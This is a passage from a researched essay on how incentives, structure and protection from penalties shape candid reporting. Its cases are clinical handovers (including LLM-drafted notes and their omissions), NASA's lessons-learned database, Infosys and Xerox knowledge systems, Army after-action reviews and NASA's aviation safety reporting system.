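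A spoken handover took 2.4 minutes per patient before the program and 2.5 minutes after it, and residents spent no more time at the computer. Leaving out important items had therefore saved them almost no time. In *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, a small study of doctors' handovers, experts judged that almost half of the essential information was missing, while more than 60 percent of what the doctors did pass on was unnecessary. This also suggests that the omissions were not just a way to save time, because a doctor who only wanted to leave early would have cut the unnecessary information first. Experts often disagree about what is essential, though, so those percentages are rough.

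Later results are more mixed. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, examined 705 electronic handovers at several hospitals. Eight of nine handover elements were still better 18 months after the I-PASS program began, but rates of readmission and several complications didn't change significantly. Many things besides the handover affect whether a surgical patient returns to hospital within 90 days, so this is weak evidence that the better notes made no difference.

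Keeping up a structured handover seems to be harder than starting one. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* calls continued compliance the most evident limitation of the program. In *Improving Patient Handoffs and Transitions in Care Among Residents*, chief residents watched 38 handovers in the I-PASS format and found failures in half of them, most often a missing plan for what might go wrong. Two-thirds of the residents had said they were very or fairly confident in their handovers.

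### How much of the failure incentives explain

If training and a template improve handovers while everyone's rewards stay the same, something other than rewards must have caused part of the earlier failure. I-PASS nearly meets this condition. Starmer and colleagues describe no bonus or penalty for handovers, and the cookies and gift cards they gave residents were for supplying data. But senior doctors were now watching, which gave residents who wanted a good reference a reason to do handovers well. The program combined so many elements that nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from knowing what to say and how much from being observed.

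A checklist on its own is a cleaner test. *The impact of a structured handover checklist for intraoperative staff shift changes* compared operating-room nurses who used one with nurses who didn't. For scrub nurses, who pass instruments to the surgeon, the share of information missing from handovers fell from 18 to about 12 percent with the checklist and to 15 percent without it. For circulating nurses, who fetch supplies and keep the records, it fell from about 17 to 14 percent with the checklist and barely changed without it. A checklist involves no payment or threat, so some of the information must have been missing because people forgot it or didn't know to include it.

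Even this doesn't rule out incentives altogether. A checklist saves its user the work of remembering, so it would also help a nurse who knew what to say but couldn't be bothered to recall it all. Most of the omissions remained, and the hospital studies can't show whether these came from fatigue, poor judgment about what matters, or the lack of any reward for doing better.

The 23 percent fall in errors also does not measure how much of the failure was innocent. Many of the remaining errors had nothing to do with handovers, and the residents may have kept some careless habits that a stronger incentive would have changed. The evidence suggests only that an organization with thin handover notes should check whether its staff know what to write, and have a form that asks for it, before concluding that they are protecting themselves. If the notes improve and then get worse again once nobody is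 monitoring them, incentives become a more likely explanation.

### Copied and machine-written handovers

Electronic records make it easier to fill in a form by copying an earlier note. A reviewer who only checks for empty boxes will pass the copy, but an entry such as "awaiting scan" may no longer be true. Repetition is common enough that Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, had their software look for duplicate sentences before it summarized a patient's records.

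Hospitals have begun to let language models draft the notes. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in three hospitals in Taiwan. It collects each patient's test results, vital signs and other records, and uses Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to turn them into a draft. A nurse reviews the draft, corrects it and clicks to confirm. Nurses took an average of 3.5 to 4.3 minutes per patient in the month before the change, depending on the hospital and shift, and 1.2 to 2.5 minutes in the three months after it.

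Chen and colleagues estimate that this saved 474 to 981 hours of work a month across the three hospitals, a real benefit to nurses who are short of time. But no one can tell from the logs whether a nurse who confirmed a draft after a minute had checked it carefully or hardly read it. She still has the same reasons to hurry, and the draft makes it easier to produce a complete-looking note without thinking about the patient.

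Hartman and colleagues trained a model on records from a New York emergency department to write handover notes. Three physicians then rated the model's notes and the doctors' own notes for 50 patients. The doctors' notes scored 4.36 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.50 for safety, while the model's scored 4.04 and 4.06. The raters had helped to build the system, and the lead author worked for a company, Abstractive Health, so any bias probably favored the model.

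Automated scores gave the opposite result. On one measure of word-pair overlap with a reference note, the model scored 0.32 and the doctors 0.09. The researchers had trained the model on notes from the same edited set as the reference notes, so it had learned to write in that style. A hospital that relied on these scores would have preferred the notes that its own physicians considered less safe.

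The most common fault in machine-written notes seems to be omission. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 summarize 100 emergency visits. Of the summaries, 47 percent left out relevant information, 42 percent contained something that wasn't in the record, and 10 percent contained inaccuracies. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital compared 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which the model had written. They found the model's summaries about as correct as the physicians' and more concise, but less complete. Both clinicians reviewing a summary trusted it in 95.5 percent of cases when a physician had written it and 85.3 percent when the model had. Newer models may leave out less.

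Nobody had rewarded these models for hiding anything, and they had no shift to finish, but they still left things out. This is another reason not to assume a motive behind every gap in a human note.

Some mistakes in model-written summaries would be hard for a hurried reader to catch. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, a model summarized calls about heart attack patients and several times recorded a drug as given when the doctor had only considered it or had it ready. The next team might then withhold a dose that the patient needed.

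*For the record*, a review of software that turns spoken consultations into notes, cites work in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. The paper also warns that omissions are especially hard to spot. The outgoing nurse is best placed to notice them because she has spent the shift with the patient.

The new form in Taiwan may make a nurse less likely to add what she knows. On the old form, nurses filled in a blank space for recommendations. The model now drafts that section from the patient's records, and the nurse has a separate blank box for anything else. If she is uneasy about a patient whose readings are normal, the records don't show it, so she has to type it into the box after reading a draft that already looks finished.

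## Lessons-learned databases and rewards for filling them

An engineer who records a failure in a lessons-learned database can't expect distant readers to complain about a bad entry or return the favor for a good one. Organizations therefore try to get entries in other ways, such as rules, appeals from senior managers and payment. NASA has tried all three, at least in places, and government auditors have examined the results more than once.

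### An entry's route into NASA's database

NASA set up its Lessons Learned Information System in the early 1990s so that managers could learn from earlier projects. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012) describes how a lesson is added. An engineer or manager submits it, or a committee at one of NASA's ten centers identifies it. The committee asks an expert to validate the lesson if necessary, works out a recommendation and puts the text into a standard format. The center's data manager then obtains clearances for export control, patents, legal matters and public affairs. A manager at headquarters reviews the entry, and a curator does a final quality check before uploading it.

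Several of these reviewers look for something specific, such as technology that NASA is not allowed to export. They are probably less likely to suppress an unwelcome finding than a commander who can delete criticism of himself. But anyone can search the database online, including reporters, contractors and members of Congress, so a public affairs officer may prefer mild wording. The committee also has to pass recommendations to the center's corrective action system, so an entry can create work for the writer's colleagues.

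### What managers told auditors in 2001

After NASA lost two spacecraft at Mars in 1999, a congressional subcommittee asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether NASA was applying the lessons of its failures. One of them, the Mars Polar Lander, couldn't send data during its descent and landing. According to GAO's *NASA* (2002), the agency had already learned how important such data was from the failure of an earlier spacecraft, Mars Observer. The data might not have saved the lander, but without it investigators could identify only a probable cause. The designers may have known the lesson and left the equipment out to save money, so the case doesn't show that they were unaware of it.

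In June and July 2001, GAO sent an online questionnaire to all 192 of NASA's program and project managers, and 115 completed it. The table shows some of the results from GAO's *Survey of NASA's Lessons Learned Process* (2001).

| Answer | Share of managers |
|---|---|
| Had submitted at least one lesson in the past two years | 23% |
| Had submitted none | 43% |
| Did not know how many they had submitted | 30% |
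| Had not known of the system before the survey | 27% |
| Had applied a lesson from the system | 17.5% |
| Found lessons useful less than a quarter of the time | 53% |
| Thought that applying lessons did only some or little good for a mission | 39% |

Managers who ignored the system may have been less likely to answer a survey about it, so these figures could overstate its use. Managers who answered said they learned mostly from engineering reviews, project briefings and conversations with colleagues. They knew much less about lessons from other centers than about those from their own.

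Many managers wrote that people were reluctant to share failures, although GAO doesn't give a count. One said people were unwilling to "air dirty laundry" because someone who had made a mistake "might not be deemed to be a good project manager". Another wrote that "People are never rewarded for telling about how they screwed-up" and that they feared for their careers.

Others complained about the time it took to agree on the right lesson and describe it helpfully. The database held more than 900 entries, and one official said that going through them had taken about two weeks. Another respondent complained of having to weed out irrelevant lessons to reach a few "jewels". NASA kept entries indefinitely without checking whether they were still current. GAO found that NASA counted visits and searches but not how often projects applied a lesson. NASA therefore couldn't have rewarded writers for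 lessons that helped others.

### The audit of 2012

A decade later, the Inspector General's staff surveyed the managers of 28 projects that NASA had launched between January 2005 and May 2011. Of the 16 who had used the system, only six called it useful. The other ten said it hadn't contributed to their project's success or helped them manage it. One manager found nothing useful but could say that the project had "checked this box". Like the Army's compliance reports, such a search meets a requirement without serving its purpose.

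Twelve of the 28 managers had contributed lessons. Only ten knew of the rule requiring them to, and some of those ten admitted that they had not complied. Several others had shared their lessons outside the database. One team applied its lessons to the next satellite in its series, another published technical reports, and a third spoke at NASA's project management conferences. An audit that counts database entries leaves out this sharing, although the people building the next satellite probably needed those lessons most.

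One manager called documenting lessons "essentially unfunded scope", work nobody had budgeted for, on projects already short of money and time. He added that teams disband soon after launch. NASA had also relaxed its rules. The 2002 and 2005 versions asked for lessons throughout a project, while the 2007 version asked for them only at the end, when the project's first manager may have left without recording the early lessons.

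NASA's Office of Inspector General blames the weaker rule for part of the shortage of entries, but the yearly counts in the same audit don't fit that explanation well. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) is a center in California that a university runs under contract to NASA.

| Year | Entries from JPL | Entries from the rest of NASA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14 | 73 | 87 |
| 2006 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
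| 2007 | 12 | 9 | 21 |
| 2008 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 2009 | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| 2010 | 10 | 84 | 94 |

The yearly total fell to 20 in 2006, the year before NASA relaxed the rule, and barely changed until 2010. The high totals in 2005 and 2010 came largely from batches. In 2005, two centers, Ames and Dryden, together filed 54 entries, and neither filed more than three in any later year. In 2010, the Kennedy Space Center filed 78 entries about the Space Shuttle. Excluding that batch, NASA added 100 entries from 2006 through 2010, 57 of them from JPL.

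### Why JPL wrote more

Funding doesn't explain JPL's lead. From fiscal year 2008 to 2010, headquarters gave JPL $70,000 for lessons-learned work, and JPL contributed 35 entries, or $2,000 per entry. The Glenn Research Center in Ohio received about $470,000 and contributed 5, or about $94,000 per entry. The comparison is unfair to Glenn because part of its money paid for knowledge sharing across the agency, and JPL added some of its own funds. But the auditors found little connection between funding and entries at the other centers either.

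Following the procedure doesn't explain it, since JPL and Glenn were the only two centers that fully complied with NASA's rules for handling lessons. Both had a committee that ran the process, promoted the use of lessons and linked them to engineering standards.

JPL also had its own lessons process, which covered all its projects, and its managers paid more attention to it than to the agency's database. The auditors don't claim that this process produced the extra entries, but it could have. JPL engineers were writing partly for colleagues on the same site, and the rest of NASA received the entries as well. JPL may also have had more to write about, since it supplied 11 of the 28 managers in the survey.

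### The system since 2012

The Inspector General questioned whether NASA was prudent to spend roughly $750,000 a year on the system. NASA's Chief Engineer replied that monthly usage figures justified the spending. He also agreed to appoint a chief knowledge officer and to have a knowledge-sharing strategy ready by March 2013.

NASA still calls the system its main way of collecting and sharing lessons, alongside courses, webinars and a series of articles called Spotlight on Lessons Learned. It also says it automatically notifies registered users when a new lesson matches their interests, which addresses one of the complaints from 2001.

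NASA's *LLIS Data Instructions*, a guide for programmers, describes a collection of about 2,100 documents, more than twice as many as in 2002. That growth is weak evidence of a recovery, because a few batches like the one on the Space Shuttle could account for much of it, and it doesn't show how many people read the entries. The guide also explains how to download the collection for analysis, so software could do the two weeks of reading that deterred managers.

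### How low readership sustains itself

Low readership and poor entries can reinforce each other. Suppose a search takes a manager one day and a useful entry saves him four. Searching is then worthwhile if at least one search in four succeeds. Suppose also that an engineer will spend an extra half-day making an entry specific only if he expects at least ten people to read it. The same people could then end up with a useful database or a useless one, depending on how often searches succeed at first. If half succeed, managers keep searching, so engineers expect readers and write specific entries, which keep the database useful. If only one in ten succeeds, managers stop searching, so engineers write hasty entries and the database stays useless.

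In the second situation, small improvements don't last. If the success rate doubles from one search in ten to two in ten, searching still isn't worth a manager's time, so managers stay away and engineers see no new readers. To last, an improvement has to lift the rate above one in four, and managers have to hear about it. The 53 percent of managers who found lessons useful less than a quarter of the time in 2001 may have been below that threshold, although its true value depends on how much a good lesson saves.

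In February 2009, NASA's Chief Engineer and its head of safety wrote to all centers about improvements to the lessons-learned system. They asked each team to hold a lessons-learned workshop as soon as it finished major work, while memories were fresh. The Chief Engineer later acknowledged that the letter had produced no measurable improvement in how centers used the process. The letter gave engineers good advice about when to record a lesson, but little reason to expect that anyone would read it.

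NASA's *Lessons Learned Not Being Inputted Into Lessons Learned Information System (LLIS) Database* (2002), itself an entry in the database, records that projects weren't meeting the formal requirement to document their lessons there.

The evidence for this loop is indirect. Neither GAO nor the Inspector General tracked whether individual writers took less care as readership fell, and neither compared entries with independent records of the same projects. JPL's steady output shows that some people keep writing even when few managers elsewhere are reading.

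### Fear, lack of time and poor search

Fear, lack of time and poor search would each affect the database differently. If fear were the main reason for the shortage of entries, people would still file their successes, but managers complained to GAO that the database contained too few positive lessons. Lack of time explains this better, because a success takes about as long to write up as a failure.

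Fear could still have played a large part. Some managers said that NASA's culture treated any lesson as an admission of failure, which would discourage people from filing successes too. Many of the failures in the database may have come from accident investigations, from which NASA requires lessons. An investigator describing somebody else's failure has less to lose than the person responsible. The database is most likely to be missing mistakes that never caused an accident and are known only to the people who made them.

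Poor search keeps readers away and affects writers only indirectly, through the loop. After GAO's report, NASA accepted entries in more formats and launched a new website that made the system easier to search. Managers in the 2012 audit still called it outdated and hard to use. Six of the 28, or 21 percent, found it useful, compared with the 17.5 percent who had applied a lesson from it in the earlier survey. The comparison is rough because the surveys asked different questions of different managers, but it gives no sign that better search made the system much more useful. Search also can't find a relevant lesson for a new instrument if nobody has built anything similar.

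Managers didn't cite fear as a reason to the Inspector General. It may have faded by then, but the way the auditors asked could also explain why managers didn't mention it. GAO had asked about barriers to sharing across NASA, so a manager could describe other people's fears. The Inspector General's staff asked managers about their own projects, and it is safer to tell an auditor that you are too busy than that you are afraid of looking incompetent.

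NASA could separate the effects of lack of time and fear by changing one thing at a time. It could pay for two days of writing on some projects and let engineers on others submit lessons anonymously. If the funded projects filed more lessons about both successes and failures, lack of time was a large part of the problem. If anonymity brought in more lessons about failures but few extra about successes, fear was a large part of it.

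### Paying for what others use

By 2001, NASA's Langley Research Center had begun paying scientists for sharing knowledge that other people reused, once the reuse was documented. This is close to outcome grading, but reused knowledge doesn't always help. A scientist whose bad advice misled three projects would have three documented uses. The person reusing the knowledge may also have to do some of the paperwork for a reward that goes to someone else.

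GAO doesn't report how much Langley paid or whether sharing increased. Langley contributed only 11 entries to NASA's database between 2005 and 2010, 8 of them in the first year. Its scientists may have shared knowledge in other ways, and the scheme may have ended by then, so the low count isn't much evidence against paying for reuse.

Ford gave employees reasons both to read its database and to contribute to it. Each plant had to raise its productivity by 5 percent a year, and the database offered practices that could help. Experts checked the practices for accuracy, and new ones appeared whenever a manager opened the system. Ford rewarded employees whose lessons it adopted and evaluated managers each year on how well they shared knowledge. GAO chose Ford because of its reputation for managing knowledge and relied on the company's own managers and documents, so the account may leave out what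 went wrong.

### Points for entries at Infosys

Infosys, an Indian software company, paid for entries directly and had to change the rules within about a year. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles in the Management of Knowledge* (Garud and Kumaraswamy, 2005) is based on a three-year study of its efforts, including 56 interviews and 45 days that a member of the research team spent inside the company.

Infosys had built a central website called KShop for project proposals, case studies and reusable code, but few employees used it. They were used to asking each other, and one associate vice president said he could post a question and get several answers from around the world within five or ten minutes. In early 2001, the company began awarding points, called knowledge currency units, to employees who contributed to KShop or reviewed other people's contributions. Employees could exchange the points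 for money or prizes, and a scoreboard on the site showed everyone's total.

The scheme was a clear success by volume. Within a year, employees had contributed more than 2,400 items, nearly a fifth of the workforce had contributed at least one, and the company had awarded over 130,000 points.

The volunteer reviewers couldn't keep up, however. Items of doubtful quality began to appear on the site, and colleagues rated some of them highly. A manager told Garud and Kumaraswamy that some people were "gaming the system". A colleague loses nothing by giving a high rating and may hope for one in return. Returning favors encourages neighboring shifts to write each other careful handover notes, but here it could make the ratings worthless.

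The extra items also made KShop slower to use. A member of the team that ran it described an employee who finds three documents, spends two or three days reading them and learns nothing useful. Many projects lasted only six weeks to three months, so three days could be a tenth of the working time. Some employees said it was quicker to do the work themselves or ask someone they knew. The points rewarded the part of sharing that the company could count, and people did more of that part, as the theory of measured effort predicts. Infosys ended up in the same loop as NASA, except that it had plenty of entries but too few good ones.

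Some employees who had shared their knowledge for free began to ask why they shouldn't be paid for it like everyone else. The company worried that this would damage the habit of freely asking and answering questions. Garud and Kumaraswamy report this concern but didn't measure whether people actually helped each other less. The same manager who complained of gaming said some groups didn't care about the points but contributed at least as much as the rest of the company combined. If he was right, Infosys was paying for a lot of work it would have received anyway.

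In April 2002, Infosys changed the scheme:

- Recognition counted for more, and employees needed more points before they could claim money.
- Scores now depended partly on how useful an item had been to the people who used it.
- Anyone who gave a high rating had to supply tangible proof that the item deserved it.
- Reviewers received far fewer points than before.

Over the next two quarters, new contributors per quarter fell by nearly 37 percent and new items by about 26 percent. Contributions then leveled off and began to grow again at a pace the company could manage. Users said they found things more easily and that the items were better.

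The drop suggests that many people had been contributing for the money. It doesn't show how many of the missing items were worthless, because employees with good ideas may also have stopped contributing when the payment became harder to get. The evidence for better quality is weaker, since it rests on what users said. Infosys also made other changes around the same time. It redesigned project forms so that software could extract knowledge from them, and asked a volunteer on each project team to make sure the team recorded what it had learned. Either change could have improved the items even if the points had stayed the same.

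Garud and Kumaraswamy conclude that a company faces trouble whether or not it rewards contributions. KShop might have stayed nearly empty without an incentive, but with one it filled up with items that drove readers away, and some teams kept their best material in their own collections. Managers therefore have to keep watching for side effects and adjusting the rules. *What Cost Knowledge Management?*, another study of Infosys, likewise finds that such programs need continuous modification and maintenance. An organization that budgets only for the rewards will probably underestimate the cost.

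### Tips for copier repairs

Xerox, by contrast, relied mainly on recognition rather than a payment per tip to fill Eureka, a database of tips for the technicians who repaired its copiers. Technicians wrote the tips, other technicians checked them, and the author's name stayed on each one.

Copier repair suits such a system unusually well. Many technicians work on the same model and meet the same fault, so a good tip has readers right away. They can test it on the next broken machine, and a tip that fails embarrasses its named author. A NASA manager who reads about staffing problems on an earlier spacecraft may wait years to learn whether the advice was sound, and even then he can't rerun his project without the advice to compare the results. Putting authors' names on NASA's entries would therefore do less to reward good advice, and it might discourage people from admitting failures.

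### Lessons for show and lessons nobody asked for

In 2009 the political scientist Thomas Birkland argued that many lessons-learned reports on disasters are "fantasy documents", which organizations produce to show that they have done something. Such reports often appear too soon after a disaster for anyone to know whether the organization has changed. People can also read lessons just to show that they have done so, as the NASA manager did who searched the database to check a box.

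GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which agencies' own policies didn't require them to collect lessons. GAO examined 13 purchases of AI systems by the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and by the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. In April 2025, the White House budget office had told agencies to share what they learned from such purchases through a common online collection. None of the four was systematically collecting lessons. Officials explained that their agencies' policies didn't require it, and GAO confirmed this by reading the policies.

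The Department of Veterans Affairs tried software that scanned veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts. It dropped the software in January 2023, after officials decided it didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. They recorded no lessons, although the department was buying several other AI systems for suicide prevention. At the Federal Emergency Management Agency, staff found that a model for assessing storm and flood damage from aerial images had trouble distinguishing types of dwellings. They told the vendor but left no record for colleagues elsewhere who might use the same contract. The agency later extended its use of the vendor by 12 months, and by February 2026 it had retired the system.

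GAO reports no sign of concealment, although the officials had some reason to avoid writing a record of either case, since it would have documented a disappointing purchase. Officials were willing to describe problems when GAO staff asked. Those in charge of Maven, a military system that analyzes images to identify possible targets, said their early contracts lacked the requirements they needed to hold vendors to account. Nobody had asked for such lessons in writing before, and an official who volunteered one would have done extra work for no credit.

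GAO recommended that all four agencies require staff to collect lessons and submit them to the common collection. All four agreed, and Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026. At NASA, only 10 of 28 managers knew about their existing requirement, which suggests that a requirement won't achieve much by itself.

Readers already want the new collection, which is one advantage it has over NASA's. Officials at every agency GAO studied said they had to work out how to buy AI on their own and that lessons from other buyers would help. They particularly wanted contract terms that an agency had already vetted. It would be sensible to start with these, because a buyer can use a good clause the same day and its author doesn't have to admit a failure. The agencies would also need to remove old clauses as AI products and prices change. If they kept every entry indefinitely, as NASA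 did, buyers would soon have to search through obsolete clauses to find a current one.

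## Conditions under which people report candidly

In 2008, NASA added only 20 entries to its lessons-learned database. The agency also runs a system for pilots, mechanics and other aviation workers to report hazards and their own mistakes. That system now generally gets more than 10,000 reports a month, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The comparison isn't entirely fair, because aviation has far more people who could file reports, and those reports don't go through a committee. But a pilot who reports a mistake can also avoid a penalty for it, while an engineer who filed a lesson mostly got extra work.

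Protecting people from penalties is one way to make candor less risky. The U.S. Army was developing another way, based on group discussion and recorded facts, at about the time NASA's aviation system began.

### The Army's after-action review

Until the early 1970s, umpires decided who had won an Army field exercise. *Foundations of the After Action Review Process* (Morrison and Meliza, 1999) describes how an umpire weighed factors such as the attackers' numbers, speed and how much noise they made. The senior umpire later lectured the soldiers on their errors. Soldiers resented these lectures and often didn't believe them, because they rested largely on opinion. Soldiers therefore had reason to argue with the umpire and little reason to volunteer mistakes the umpire had missed.

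In the mid-1970s, Army researchers replaced the lecture with the after-action review. They borrowed partly from S. L. A. Marshall, a military historian who questioned groups of soldiers right after fights during the Second World War. They also had new equipment that showed who had hit whom. At first, each soldier wore a numbered helmet and had a telescope on his rifle. To shoot an opponent, he read the number through the telescope, fired a blank and told a controller the number. A second controller then declared the opponent a casualty. Lasers later identified hits more accurately.

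According to Garvin, Army guidelines give a quarter of a review's time to agreeing on what the unit set out to do and what happened, a quarter to the causes, and half to what to do next time. Settling the facts first probably makes people more candid. Once everyone agrees that a platoon arrived twenty minutes late, its leader gains nothing by denying it and can only discuss the reasons.

At the training centers, the facilitator is an experienced soldier from outside the unit who has followed it through the exercise. He mostly asks questions, and participants may do as much as 75 percent of the talking. He asks how the platoon could have escorted a convoy better, and avoids asking its officer about his personal failings. He also tries to get commanders to admit a mistake early, because others then speak more freely. In the field, officers often have to lead their own reviews. This works in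 small squads, but an officer told Garvin that in larger units "too often, the person in charge is intimidating".

Recorded data can rule out some false accounts. Morrison and Meliza give the example of a simulated engagement in which only two of a platoon's four tanks fired. Soldiers could learn this by watching a replay for 15 minutes, or see it at once in a table of rounds fired. Some reviews also include soldiers who played the enemy, who know what they saw and how many casualties they took. Neither source can show whether the crews that didn't fire misunderstood an order or lost their nerve.

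The promise of protection also has limits. Facilitators tell soldiers that the discussion will stay in house and nobody will relay it to their bosses. But Morrison and Meliza write that the unit's commander uses feedback from the review to assess the unit's performance. A commander who was in the room will remember a soldier's admission even if it never appears in the soldier's evaluation.

### What experiments on reviews measure

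Early Army studies found that the new exercises trained soldiers well, but the studies didn't test the reviews separately. Many later experiments compared people who held a review with people who didn't, or the same people before and after one. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) pooled 61 such studies, covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals, and found an average benefit of d = 0.79.

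The statistic d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. If crews without a review average 70, with a standard deviation of 10, a d of 0.79 means crews with a review average 77.9. If scores follow a bell curve, the average crew with a review scores higher than about 79 percent of crews without one.

An earlier meta-analysis, published in 2013, found d = 0.67 across 46 samples, or 0.54 after leaving out three studies with unusually large effects. It describes 0.67 as an improvement of about 25 percent, which refers to a move from the 50th to the 75th percentile and doesn't mean that a team gets 25 percent more done.

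The two analyses differ on what makes a review work. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews*, a summary of this research for child welfare agencies, reports that reviews work particularly well when participants have an objective record of the event, such as a video. In the 2013 analysis, reviews with recordings or similar aids did only slightly better than those without (0.66 against 0.62), but only six samples clearly lacked such aids. Benefits in that analysis were also much larger when a facilitator led the review, although only two samples had no facilitator. In the later research, teams did better when they led their own reviews, while individuals did better with an expert.

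The 2013 analysis included only reviews meant for learning, so it can't show whether people learn more from them than from reviews meant for evaluation. It cites research on performance appraisals in which people who expected punitive consequences became more defensive and shared less information. That research makes the Army's rule against using admissions in evaluations seem sensible, but it didn't test the rule.

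These experiments measure what people think, know and do after a review, but not whether the accounts they gave in it were true, whether anyone wrote them down, or whether another team ever used them. A crew could improve a great deal after a review even if its leader kept quiet about his worst mistake. Most of the studies also took place in training. Of the 46 samples in the 2013 analysis, 40 came from simulations, where admitting a mistake usually has milder consequences than it does after real damage.

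### A go-between for pilots and their regulator

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) grew out of a crash that better reporting might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Dulles Airport near Washington misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning everyone else.

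The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started its own reporting program in May 1975. The FAA promised on the reporting form not to discipline anyone involved in an incident that was reported within five days. The promise did not cover accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence or willful misconduct. Most aviation groups opposed the program anyway. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, explains that they distrusted the FAA and believed it had manipulated or left out data from an earlier study of near misses. Pilots would also have been reporting their own mistakes to the agency that could fine them or suspend their licenses.

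The FAA therefore asked NASA to collect the reports, which it began doing in April 1976. NASA had researchers who studied human error, and it had no power to punish pilots. The FAA pays for the system and still offers to waive penalties. Linda Connell of ASRS told General Aviation News (2012) that asking people what really went on and then prosecuting them "would doom it from the beginning".

In Eisenbraun's account of the early years, a lawyer or pilot at NASA first checked each report for crimes and accidents. NASA sent any report that described one to the Justice Department or to accident investigators, with the writer's name attached. For the other reports, an analyst could phone the writer for details. The analyst then detached the strip that identified the writer and deleted anything else that might do so, ideally within 72 hours. NASA returned the strip to the writer as proof of filing.

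NASA's *ASRS Database Online* calls the resulting accounts "sanitized", meaning that NASA has removed identifying details but kept unwelcome facts. Aviation groups agreed to support the original system only after the FAA accepted that the database would not name airlines or give the make and model of aircraft. Removing details also deprives readers of useful information. AOPA's *Secret is safe* notes that the reports replace an airport's real name with the code ZZZ, so a pilot who reads that the taxiway signs at ZZZ are confusing doesn't know where to be careful.

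However, NASA can warn the responsible authority about a particular place. On a moonless night near Las Vegas, a controller cleared a pilot to descend to 3,500 feet where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. The pilot landed safely and filed what was the second report of the same problem. After NASA passed on the warning, the FAA changed its procedures at Las Vegas.

A confidential report can't replace a handover note. The flight crew at Syracuse needed to know about the tug before takeoff, and a report to NASA a few days later would have been useless to them. A warning to the next shift can't easily be anonymous either, because the next shift knows who worked before it.

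### Two kinds of protection

ASRS offers writers both confidentiality and a waiver of penalties. The waiver probably attracts more reports of mistakes that somebody else could have seen. If a controller saw a pilot's mistake on radar, the FAA may hear about it anyway, so the waiver gives the pilot a strong reason to report it. If the pilot is sure that nobody else noticed, the waiver doesn't help him, because the FAA would never have penalized him. Confidentiality lets him report the mistake without creating a new risk, but he still needs some reason to bother. In the disclosure inequality, confidentiality removes a disadvantage of reporting, while the waiver adds a benefit for the writer, not the reader.

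The waiver was originally broader. Most of the differences in the table date from 1979, and NASA lists the current conditions.

| Term | 1976 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Who escapes a penalty | Everyone involved, if anyone reports the incident | Only a person who files a report |
| Deadline | 5 days | 10 days |
| Earlier violations | No effect | No finding of a violation in the previous five years |
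| What the FAA does | Stops its investigation once it learns of a report | Can investigate fully and record a violation |

*FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, by the law firm Shackelford, explains that a pilot with a valid waiver avoids the penalty for breaking a rule but is still found to have broken it. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations. A separate regulation forbids the FAA to use the report itself as evidence in disciplinary cases, with exceptions for crimes and accidents.

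### When the FAA changed the protection

If people report because they are protected, reports should fall when the protection ends. Supporters of ASRS told Congress in 1979 that this had happened before. In 1968, the FAA began giving immunity to people who reported near misses between aircraft. According to their testimony, as Eisenbraun recounts it, the FAA revoked this immunity after about a year, reports fell dramatically, and the FAA abandoned the program because it was getting too few.

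FAA documents contradict part of this account. FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) extended the immunity through the end of 1971. The agency's official chronology, which a former controller reproduced in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007), confirms that the immunity lasted four years. The chronology also gives a different reason for ending it, namely that later reports had only confirmed the first year's findings. Reports may well have dropped once the immunity ended, but the testimony came from people defending immunity at the time, and Eisenbraun gives no counts.

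The change from the FAA's program to NASA's is more informative. Reports rose roughly tenfold when NASA took over, according to the same testimony. The FAA had already been offering immunity for about a year, so immunity alone can't explain the increase. The main change was that reports went to NASA instead of the FAA, which could punish pilots. But aviation groups had also agreed to recommend the new system to their members, so it's hard to say how much of the increase came from confidentiality and how much from the endorsement.

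In 1979, the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish the waiver while keeping confidentiality. After pilots, controllers and members of Congress objected, he settled for the narrower terms. Eisenbraun, writing soon afterwards, thought the change could either reduce or increase the number of reports. Some people with an earlier violation might stop reporting because they no longer qualified for the waiver. But everyone else in a cockpit now had to file a separate report to be protected, so the number of reports could rise without any increase in candor.

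ASRS was receiving a little over 5,000 reports a year before the change and now receives more than that in a typical month. The narrower waiver clearly didn't destroy the system, but we can't tell how it affected candor, because air traffic has grown enormously and filing has become easier. Controllers also write a much smaller share of the reports, down from 44.5 percent of the early ones to 3 percent (266 of 8,846) of those that arrived in February 2026. In 1979 the president of the controllers' union warned that his members would be reluctant to implicate colleagues who no longer had immunity. The decline fits his warning but doesn't confirm it, since controllers can now use a reporting program of their own.

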